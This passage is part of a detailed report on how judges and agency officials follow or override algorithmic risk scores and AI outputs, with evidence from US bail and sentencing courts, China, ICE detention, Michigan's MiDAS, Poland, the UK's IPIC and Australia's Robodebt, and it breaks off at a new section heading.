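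*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used interim data on 1,891 cases. Commissioners' decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in 24.5% of cases when they saw it and 30.1% when they did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The roughly 75% agreement rate at hearings with a score overstates the PSA's influence, because commissioners would have agreed with it in about 70% of cases anyway.

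In both places, judges rejected harsh advice much more often than lenient advice. The Dane County figures below come from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| | Departures from advice to release | Departures from advice to detain or set cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | about 12% | over half |
| Dane County, score shown | 11% | 48% |
| Dane County, score hidden | 15% | 57% |

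Judges do take the scores into account, however. In the mid-Atlantic city, the recommendation switches from release to detention when the score for new crime rises from 5 to 6, and the share of defendants released drops by nearly 14 percentage points at that point. In Dane County, 58% of defendants who scored 5 for new crime were free to leave without paying when the commissioner had not seen the score, compared with 45% when the commissioner had. The Dane County figures come from the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024).

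A score's influence can also fade. In 2011 Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. The legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases there for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases, and over time judges returned to their old habits. With more people released, more defendants also missed court or committed crimes before trial.

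Averages like these can hide a large effect on close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30–40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed an official recommendation has some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a serious crime.

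Judges facing an election have more to fear from a crime committed by a defendant they released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and the rate at which defendants missed court or were rearrested barely changed. Voters thus had some influence over these judges, but it led them to follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

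### Whether the departures help

To judge an override, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. When a judge jails someone whom the tool would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

d = M(judge) − M(tool).

M(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who miss court or are rearrested. M(tool) is what that share would have been if the court had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with those the tool scored lowest. A judge who is stricter or more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order has a d of zero. A positive d means the judge is worse than the tool at choosing whom to release.

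Estimating M(tool) requires a guess about how much misconduct there would have been among the people judges jailed, had they been released. The city assigns judges by shift, which is close to random, so different judges see similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues looked at how misconduct among defendants below a given score changed as judges released more of them, and extended the trend to the point where all of them go free.

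On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the 62 judges, 90% did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. If researchers ignored the random assignment and assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But Angelova and colleagues got similar answers when they extended the trend in several different ways.

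The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, so an agency could not have told them apart by override rates alone. They also had similar amounts of experience, but they differed in how they used information that the tool left out. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and not enough to aggravating factors that predict a lot. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a different defendant, released before trial, was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they ranked race and other demographic factors as far more important than the better judges did, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money.

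An earlier study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, also found that judges were inconsistent. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. This suggests that judges know a good deal about risk but apply that knowledge unevenly.

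The evidence from Dane County seems to contradict these findings. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing commissioners the PSA did not make their decisions significantly more accurate, and that following the PSA automatically would have made them worse. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. To compare the options, the researchers gave each wrongly lenient decision a cost of 1 and each unnecessary cash bail a cost of ℓ, so that

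total cost = wrongly lenient decisions + ℓ × unnecessary cash bail.

For missed court dates, the commissioners alone did better than the PSA alone whenever ℓ was at least 1.63. For violent crime, they did better even at an ℓ of 0.35, where an unnecessary cash bail counted about a third as much as a wrongly lenient decision. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any value of ℓ between 0.01 and 100.

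The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the tool ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as issued. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners without the score imposed it in about 25%. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them, so a judge who rejects its recommendation and releases someone may be correcting the county's policy rather than the tool's prediction. The tools may also differ in quality. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local data, while Griffin and colleagues found that defendants with high PSA scores in Dane County missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores.

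Even perfect advice might have changed little in Dane County. In the final results, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when commissioners had the PSA, compared with 27% when commissioners did not have it, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, most choices between following and overriding the score had no effect on crime or court attendance, though they still determined which defendants had to pay bail.

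### When a judge wants something else

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city have one legal aim, which is to release most people while limiting misconduct. A sentencing judge may also consider how much punishment an offender deserves, so when the judge departs from the risk score, what looks like a bad prediction may be a deliberate choice.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. In the 2019 version of the paper, they compared offenders just above and below the cutoff for a recommendation of an alternative to jail or prison. They found that those who narrowly received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. They also found that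 fewer than half of all offenders recommended for an alternative got one.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing how sentences changed for offenders who were eligible for scoring and for those who were not. Judges gave less prison time to people with low scores and more to people with high scores, but total imprisonment stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

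Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. The policy raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that strict obedience would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young. By departing from the recommendations, judges protected young defendants but made the programme less effective at its main aim of reducing imprisonment. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much someone values mercy towards the young.

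The same discretion also allowed bias. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities did not measurably change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores.

Judges also frustrated a policy that was meant to be harsher, because they still had effective authority over the sentence. Virginia gave sex offenders a risk score that could only authorise longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, as Albright suggests for Kentucky.

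### Have courts kept people in charge?

Courts offer some of the best evidence that officials overrule the scores machines give them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. They take the declining use of scores in Virginia as a reason to worry less about automation bias. A caseworker who changed a quarter of the computer's draft refusals would be playing a very different role from one who signed them all.

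However, the tools that judges have resisted have mostly been weak. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. As Aghion and Tirole's model implies, judges who ignore a crude points system might still defer to a system that reads the whole file and is usually right. Almost all of the American studies involve simple scores, so they cannot rule this out.

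Judges may not have been in charge of bail decisions even before risk scores were introduced. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on what prosecutors recommended. When a judge overrides a risk score to follow the prosecutor, a person is still in charge, but that person may be the prosecutor rather than the judge the law intended.

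Human authority can also cause injustice. In Harris County, Texas, judges rejected the pretrial services department's recommendations to release defendants up to 66% of the time, according to a federal court ruling described in *Judging Risk*. Counted as overrides, these decisions would look like strong evidence of human control. The court held that the county's cash bail system was unconstitutional because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice, and an appeals court agreed.

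It would be better to measure which judges improve on the advice. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that a court could gain by letting its best judges depart from the advice and limiting the others. This would make decisions more accurate by taking effective authority away from most judges, and someone would have to choose which judges to trust.

### State v. Loomis

American courts have tried to define the judge's role with a legal rule. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and a COMPAS assessment that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, and that the score improperly took his gender into account.

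In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to go on using COMPAS, within limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn judges about its weaknesses:

- The company keeps the method secret.
- The score describes groups rather than the individual.
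- Nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population.
- Some studies suggest that it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.
- Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal. *Assessing Risk*, an article about Virginia's judges, predicts that the question of fair procedure will come up again in later cases.

The ruling protects the judge's formal authority, but it is hard to enforce. The trial judge later said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. That may well be true, but an appeals court has no way to check, and a judge who had relied on the score could sincerely say the same. Participants in Green and Chen's loan experiment became more cautious after seeing risk scores, and a written warning may not prevent a similar shift in judges. Dane County could measure a risk score's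 influence only because it hid the score in half of its hearings.

### Explaining a departure in China

Chinese courts use AI far more widely, to search for similar cases, draft documents and recommend outcomes. In 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges had to consult the national "smart court" system on every case and, if they rejected its recommendation, explain why in writing.

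Later that year, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts that seems to take the opposite position. AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it is. Its output is only for reference, judges remain responsible for their rulings, and users may stop using it at any time.

A court could follow both rules at once. Judges could still depart from the score, but they would have an incentive to agree with it, as caseworkers do when they must justify only their departures. Reasons can help an appeals court distinguish a thoughtful departure from a biased one, but a court that wanted careful decisions could also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

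The 2022 opinion also lets courts use AI output as a reference when they supervise judges. If senior officials can immediately see which judges depart from the usual result, effective authority may shift to those officials rather than to the machine. Such oversight could curb corruption and arbitrary sentences, but it could also help a government control its judges. The newspaper report describes a procedure but gives no override rate, so it doesn't show how often Chinese judges defer to the AI.

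### Language models and the draft judgment

Language models can write the judgment itself. In June 2025 Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the judge had signed it. The appeals court suspected that AI had invented the cases. Judges signed lawyers' drafts long before language models existed, but a model can introduce convincing mistakes into those drafts.

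A month later, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They told the Senate in October that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that both drafts had gone out without the usual review. The parties' lawyers noticed the mistakes in both cases, but a defendant at a five-minute bail hearing would be less likely to catch one.

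Courts have responded with formal limits. Under interim guidance issued in July 2025, US federal court staff may use AI but should not delegate core judicial functions to it, including deciding cases, and should verify what it produces. The High Court of Kerala, in India, went further that month and banned its district courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. Pakistan's judiciary was more permissive when it took part in the JudgeGPT trial.

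The only direct comparison between a language model and bail decisions comes from Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3 the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the PSA, Llama 3 was harsher than the commissioners and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. The result is a poor guide to what a current model would do, because Llama 3 is now far behind the best models and was given a dozen facts rather than a case file.

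A ban on letting AI decide cases is hard to apply to AI-written drafts. A judge who asks a model to summarize the evidence may get a summary that omits the losing side's best argument, and may then decide wrongly without ever asking the model for an opinion. Kerala requires its courts to record each use of AI and how a person checked the result. If courts also kept the model's drafts, auditors could compare them with the final judgments to see how much the judges had revised them.

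## Agency records from welfare and immigration

Judges can reject a risk score without asking permission, but officials in welfare and immigration agencies usually answer to a supervisor, and many of the people whose cases they decide have no lawyer to point out a mistake. Some of these agencies record what the computer proposed and what the official did. These records cover far more cases than most experiments. Some show how often officials changed a system's output, but the records rarely show how often officials should have changed it.

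### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. In most cases the system made the fraud finding on its own. In the rest it started the case and referred it to an investigator. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the system decide alone, and it later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed.

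| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These results come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). A higher figure, 93%, appeared in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and later accounts still repeat it. That figure came from an earlier review, which covered about 22,000 of the computer-only cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

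Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. Intent mattered because Michigan law set the penalty for fraud at 400% of the overpayment, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 debt.

When the computer decided alone, the override rate was zero, so staff corrected no errors before the agency accused someone. People could still appeal, but few did. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud findings from this period, while the review reversed about 44,000 that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

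The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that investigators helped, but it is hard to tell how much. The review covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out anyone the investigators had cleared. Let e be the share of referred cases that were wrong before an investigator saw them, and r the share of the remaining findings that were wrong afterwards. If investigators cleared only people who were innocent of fraud, they must have cleared a share

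o = (e − r) / (1 − r)

of the cases. Suppose the referred cases were as bad as the computer-only ones, with 85 wrong in every 100. To bring the error rate down to 44%, investigators would have had to clear 73 of the 100, leaving 12 wrong findings and 15 right ones. They would have caught 86% of the errors, which would be excellent oversight. But it is also possible that investigators cleared nobody and simply received stronger cases. The published figures fit either story.

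An interim announcement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain why investigators failed to catch so many wrong findings. It covers about half of the cases that involved staff. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages for a three-month quarter over every week in it. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of the quarter, lost their job and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned $500 a week throughout, including the weeks when they said they had no work. An investigator who applied this rule carefully would have confirmed the false accusation. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

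The 44% figure covers findings that the agency could not support, and some of the people involved may have cheated. The agency withdrew any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were slow to cooperate.

Michigan has since barred the agency by law from finding fraud without human verification. This would have prevented the computer-only findings, but staff were involved in 22,589 of the cases, and the agency still withdrew nearly half of those. The agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million in 2017. People who sued over MiDAS waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

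### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A job centre clerk asked each person questions in a computer-based interview, and an algorithm turned the answers into a score. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. According to an article from HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. The algorithm put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

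The rules made it difficult to change a person's profile afterwards. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, reached a similar view after studying statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewing officials and unemployed people. It recommended letting people appeal against their profile.

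Under rules like these, a low override rate would be poor evidence of what clerks thought of the algorithm. A clerk who believed a profile was wrong might leave it alone because changing it was too hard. Clerks also ran the interview, so one who wanted someone to get a particular profile could choose among the 22 answers to produce it. The record would then show no override, as if the clerk had agreed with the computer.

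It is also hard to find out how many profiles were wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Are the algorithms misleading?) that outsiders often cannot tell whether the statistics behind such algorithms are sound, because access to the algorithms is restricted.

### A hotline where staff noticed

Staff did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child-maltreatment hotline with the miscalculated scores. Call workers there decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from records of the family's past contact with welfare, the courts and health services. If the model gave a child a very high risk of removal from home, the system labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation,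 but a worker could still reject it with a supervisor's approval.

A database fault sometimes fed zeros into the model in place of real information. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the workers did.

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, the score they saw made little difference to whether they investigated it. The results of the investigations provide some support for their judgement, since the visiting social worker offered the family services in more than half of the underestimated cases in that range, compared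 with 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of all cases that had it and 43% of the cases that should not have had it. The study does not report what share of the labels were wrong, but if it was 10%, workers also overrode about 33% of the correct labels. That would make them only somewhat more likely to reject a wrong label than a right one. Rejecting a correct label was not necessarily a mistake, however, because the model estimates only risk, and a worker might know, for example, that a colleague had visited the family the week before.

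The difference may come from the consequences of each kind of mistake. A call worker who trusts a mistakenly low score could leave a child in danger, while one who trusts a mistakenly high score sends a colleague on an unnecessary visit. Sentencing seems to show the opposite pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence for violent offences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high.

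The score did influence decisions. Before the county introduced it, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They still investigated about 45% of all calls, probably because the county lacked the staff to do more, so the score mainly changed which families received a visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers coped so well. They had heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The tool gave them only a number, and they might have been less inclined to check the records if it had also explained the score. The study can't show which of these explanations is right, because the county never varied the conditions. If having worked without the tool helped,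 the county may lose that advantage as these workers leave.

### Detention advice that followed the officers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since January 2013. When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, an officer fills in up to 178 fields about their health, family, criminal record and immigration history. The tool rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. It combines the ratings to recommend release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), or detention without it. In some cases it makes no recommendation. The officer must explain any disagreement with the tool, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

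DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention* (2015), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), examined 228,095 of these decisions from the tool's first 17 months. Officers overrode the tool in 49,861 cases, or 21.9%. It made no recommendation in another 18.4%, so officers rejected about 27% of the recommendations they received.

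ICE then changed the scoring, and the override rate fell to 7.6% between January and August 2014. The change brought the tool into line with what officers were already doing, so the lower rate does not by itself show that they had begun to defer to the machine. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the scoring rules after years of requests and a lawsuit. They found that ICE had reclassified some offences from low to medium risk. The case of a person with two medium ratings had once gone to a supervisor for a decision, but such a person later received a recommendation of detention without bond. In their view, the habit of detaining people shaped the tool rather than the other way round.

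ICE told DHS OIG that the changes had brought the recommendations closer to its enforcement priorities, and that some overrides were desirable because supervisors needed discretion. But DHS OIG found that ICE headquarters did not check how many people absconded after a recommendation of release, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people whom ICE had refused to release. ICE replied that it had not designed the tool to predict what judges would do. Without these checks, nobody could tell whether the 21.9% of overrides had been good decisions, or whether ICE had improved the tool by removing most of them.

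Override rates of 22% and 34% are high for officials who have to justify a departure or get it approved, so the extra work evidently does not always reduce review to automatic approval. ICE officers did that work mostly to detain people. According to Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, they overrode well over half of the recommendations to release someone and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Judges' override rates vary from place to place, but Hausman knew of no setting in which judges almost never rejected a tool's advice to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may differ because they lack judges' independence.

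Officers also could not correct errors they had no reason to suspect. Evans and Koulish found that the tool classified people facing deportation on certain domestic violence charges as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the law. These people then received paperwork that wrongly listed them as ineligible for review by an immigration judge, and they had to insist on the review to which they were entitled.

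### Removing the option to release

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor for a decision. ICE also cut the rate of referrals by two-thirds. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

In a statement quoted by Defense One (2018), DHS said it had removed the recommendation so that ICE's work would align with President Donald Trump's executive order on immigration. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing some migrants while their cases continue. ICE did not make the change to improve the tool's predictions.

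Hausman measured the effect by comparing decisions just before and just after the change. The share of people released fell from about 10% to about 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. When officers decided to release someone, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. The drop was so sudden that other causes are unlikely to explain it, but ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes.

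This is some of the clearest evidence that political leaders can direct a machine and use it to direct their own staff. The president lost no power to the system, and ICE used one update to change the advice that every officer received. A written order might have had the same effect, but officers could have argued about its meaning or applied it unevenly. As Bovens and Zouridis would predict, the people who set the system's rules gained power over the officials who used it.

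ICE had made a similar change before. Evans and Koulish found that in February 2015, under President Barack Obama, the agency dropped nearly all the tool's measures of flight risk and replaced them with the date a person entered the country. Recent arrivals were an enforcement priority at the time. Under both presidents, officers saw policy choices that looked like findings about risk.

Elected leaders may set detention policy within the law, so the objection is partly about how openly they do it. Voters could read Trump's executive order, but a change to the software is harder to see. Evans and Koulish report that even the immigration judges who review detention do not see the tool's result. They argue that the system produced unconstitutional detention on a huge scale, because the government may detain people in these civil cases only for reasons such as danger or flight risk. If they are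 right, human control of the tool caused the injustice.

Officers later overrode even fewer recommendations to detain. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a second report by the inspector general, from June 2024. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3%. As with bail, nobody knows the true error rate, but if a tenth of the recommendations were wrong, those releases could have corrected at most about a third of the errors.

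The inspector general was concerned that ICE had released people who might be dangerous. Investigators sampled 266 of these releases and found that officers had not properly justified 71% of them. The check was reasonable, since the tool had rated 328 of the people released as a high risk to the public. But if inspectors examine only releases, officers who want to avoid criticism have good reason to detain people.

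### Britain's IPIC

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year trying to obtain documents about it. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, the training materials mention applications from EU citizens to stay in the country, conditions of immigration bail, and deportations. The tool draws on records of people's health, time in detention and, in some cases, movements while wearing an electronic tag.

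Officials must explain why they reject one of IPIC's recommendations, but not why they accept one, so an official with a backlog can save time by agreeing. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Reversing both rules would make more sense for protecting people from wrongful enforcement, because rejecting a recommendation to deport leaves the person where they are.

Privacy International fears that officials will rubber-stamp the recommendations. The design gives them a reason to, but how often they do so can't be determined from the design alone. ICE officers also had to explain their disagreements, and they still overrode more than a fifth of the tool's results in its first 17 months. Finding out what happens in Britain would require the Home Office to publish how many recommendations officials reject, by type of decision, and the results of any later appeals.

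The Home Office has resisted telling outsiders even what IPIC recommends. It argues that migrants could use the information to submit false details. That would be a plausible reason to hide the exact formula, but a general list of the decisions involved would do little to help anyone deceive it. Mistakes in the underlying records make secrecy more worrying. Privacy International says that thousands of people have appeared in Home Office records with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Someone in that position may never learn that a computer recommended action against them. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes the group's August 2025 complaint to the Information Commissioner about IPIC and another automated tool.

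IPIC is now one system among many. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report published in October by the Open Rights Group, used expert interviews and official documents to list them. The Home Office is testing or using AI to:

- estimate the age of people who seek asylum
- summarise asylum interviews and information about their home countries
- search the phones of people who arrive irregularly
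- give possible sham marriages a red or green light.

An AI summary can sway an official's decision by what it leaves out, as it can in court, even though it makes no recommendation for the official to override. The Scottish National Party MP Pete Wishart, quoted in Open Rights Group's *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’*, criticised the Home Office for not telling asylum applicants when it uses AI in their cases. Applicants who do not know about a summary cannot ask to see it or challenge its contents.

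The Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and its report is more useful as a list of systems than as a measure of the harm they do. The group reports that officials often cite national security when they refuse requests for information. If so, the government is partly responsible for the lack of better evidence. Public pressure has still sometimes worked. In 2020 the Home Office withdrew an algorithm that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, after campaigners threatened to sue.

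### "A principal basis"

The US government requires its agencies to disclose more about their AI than Britain does about IPIC, but the strictest rules apply only to some uses. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies using these systems must assess their likely effects, train staff, and give the people affected a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements. Most of the protections began under President Joe Biden.

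*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) examines how DHS has applied the definition. The memorandum presumes that certain kinds of AI are high-impact. In its published inventory, DHS said that several of its tools of those kinds were not high-impact, because staff did not rely fully on the output when making decisions. Froude, an analyst at the legal organisation Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole. As long as a person makes the final decision, an agency can say that the AI was not a principal basis for it, however much the AI influenced that person.

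One such tool runs the border surveillance towers made by the company Anduril. It scans camera images, estimates whether a moving object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. Froude quotes DHS's explanation, which says that the system only alerts agents to the presence of something it has been trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where the government sends armed officers.

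DHS is right that agents can easily correct one kind of mistake. If a tower reports a person and the agents find a cow, they will know the alert was wrong. But they can check an alert only after going to the spot, and they have no reason to go where there was no alert. The decision to send agents therefore depends heavily on the AI, even if the decision to arrest does not.

Froude also criticises the exemption for ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting), an app that ICE agents use to map possible deportation targets in an area. DHS's general defence is that a person always reviews the AI's output before acting. A careful agent could read someone's file before arresting them and find that the app was mistaken. By then, however, the map may already have determined which neighbourhood the agents visit, and therefore whom else they meet there.

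Froude goes too far in arguing that nobody can review an AI's output independently because people cannot forget what they have seen. In Allegheny County, workers who had seen a score that was much too low investigated serious cases almost as if they had not seen it. And if any influence made an output a principal basis, the definition would cover nearly every tool that officials consult, including search engines. But DHS's reading is too narrow. The memorandum refers to "a" principal basis, not the only one, so an output can qualify even when officials also consider other evidence. The presence of a reviewer does little to show whether an output is a principal basis, since reviewers at ICE once overrode most recommendations to release and hardly any to detain. An agency that wants an exemption could be required to show how decisions differ when staff do not see the output.

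How an agency classifies a tool also affects what the public can learn from official counts of AI. Federal agencies reported more than 3,000 uses of AI for 2025, according to an April 2026 Nextgov article that Froude cites. That number shows how widely agencies have adopted AI, but not how much authority they have given it. A program that sorts an office's email counts as one use, as would a tool that advises on the detention of hundreds of thousands of people.

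### Decisions that leave no trace

Reviewers usually see only the cases a system has flagged. Michigan's review covered only people the agency had accused of fraud, so it could not count cheats MiDAS had missed. Suppose a system checks 10,000 claims, wrongly flags 300 and misses 200 that it should have flagged. Reviewers who examine every flag and never make a mistake will correct 300 of the 500 errors, or 60%, yet the agency's records may show perfect oversight. Allegheny County partly avoided this problem because every call reached a worker, whatever its score. Workers investigated about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores.

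Records of agreement are also hard to interpret, because officials may agree with a system for good reasons. Suppose that a caseworker decides each yes-or-no case alone and is right with probability a, while the system is right with probability m. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in a share

a(1 − m) + m(1 − a)

of cases. If both are right 95% of the time, they will disagree in 9.5% of cases. If both are right 99% of the time, they will disagree in only about 2%. They will disagree even less if they tend to make the same mistakes, as they might when both depend on the same faulty record. A caseworker who studies every file may therefore have the same low override rate as one who studies none. An agency could learn more by recording whether reviewers opened the evidence before they approved a recommendation, though opening a file does not prove that anyone read it.

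Finally, some officials do not use the system. In the 2023 fiscal year, ICE officers never completed the required assessment for 79,977 of the 244,376 people they detained, or 33%. Offices in New York and Newark completed all of their assessments, while Denver completed about a quarter. According to HSToday, officers in offices with low completion rates, such as Houston, told the inspector general that each office had the authority to "do things their way". The office that supervised the system had closed in January 2017, and nobody had taken over its job.

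## Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to claim back welfare payments. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the calculation behind the debts. Public inquiries have largely established who knew the system was wrong and why they let it run. Agency records seldom show this, though they can show how often officials overruled a computer.

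The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law. The Department of Human Services operated the scheme and ran Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits.

### From a tax record to a debt

The judge who approved the first settlement with the scheme's victims, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, described how it worked:

1. A computer compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income a person had declared to Centrelink.
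2. If the figures differed, it sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure.
3. If the person did not explain the difference, it spread the income evenly over the fortnights of the period under review, often a whole year of 26 fortnights.
4. It recalculated the person's benefits from this averaged income and demanded repayment of any excess.
5. If the person did not pay, the government could take the money.

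The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work, so their average income may differ from what they earned in most fortnights.

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* pointed out that the scheme ran on fixed rules and was not AI. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) notes that such programs tend to behave more predictably than AI. Anyone who knew the averaging rule could have worked out one of Robodebt's errors on paper.

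### A debt from truthful answers

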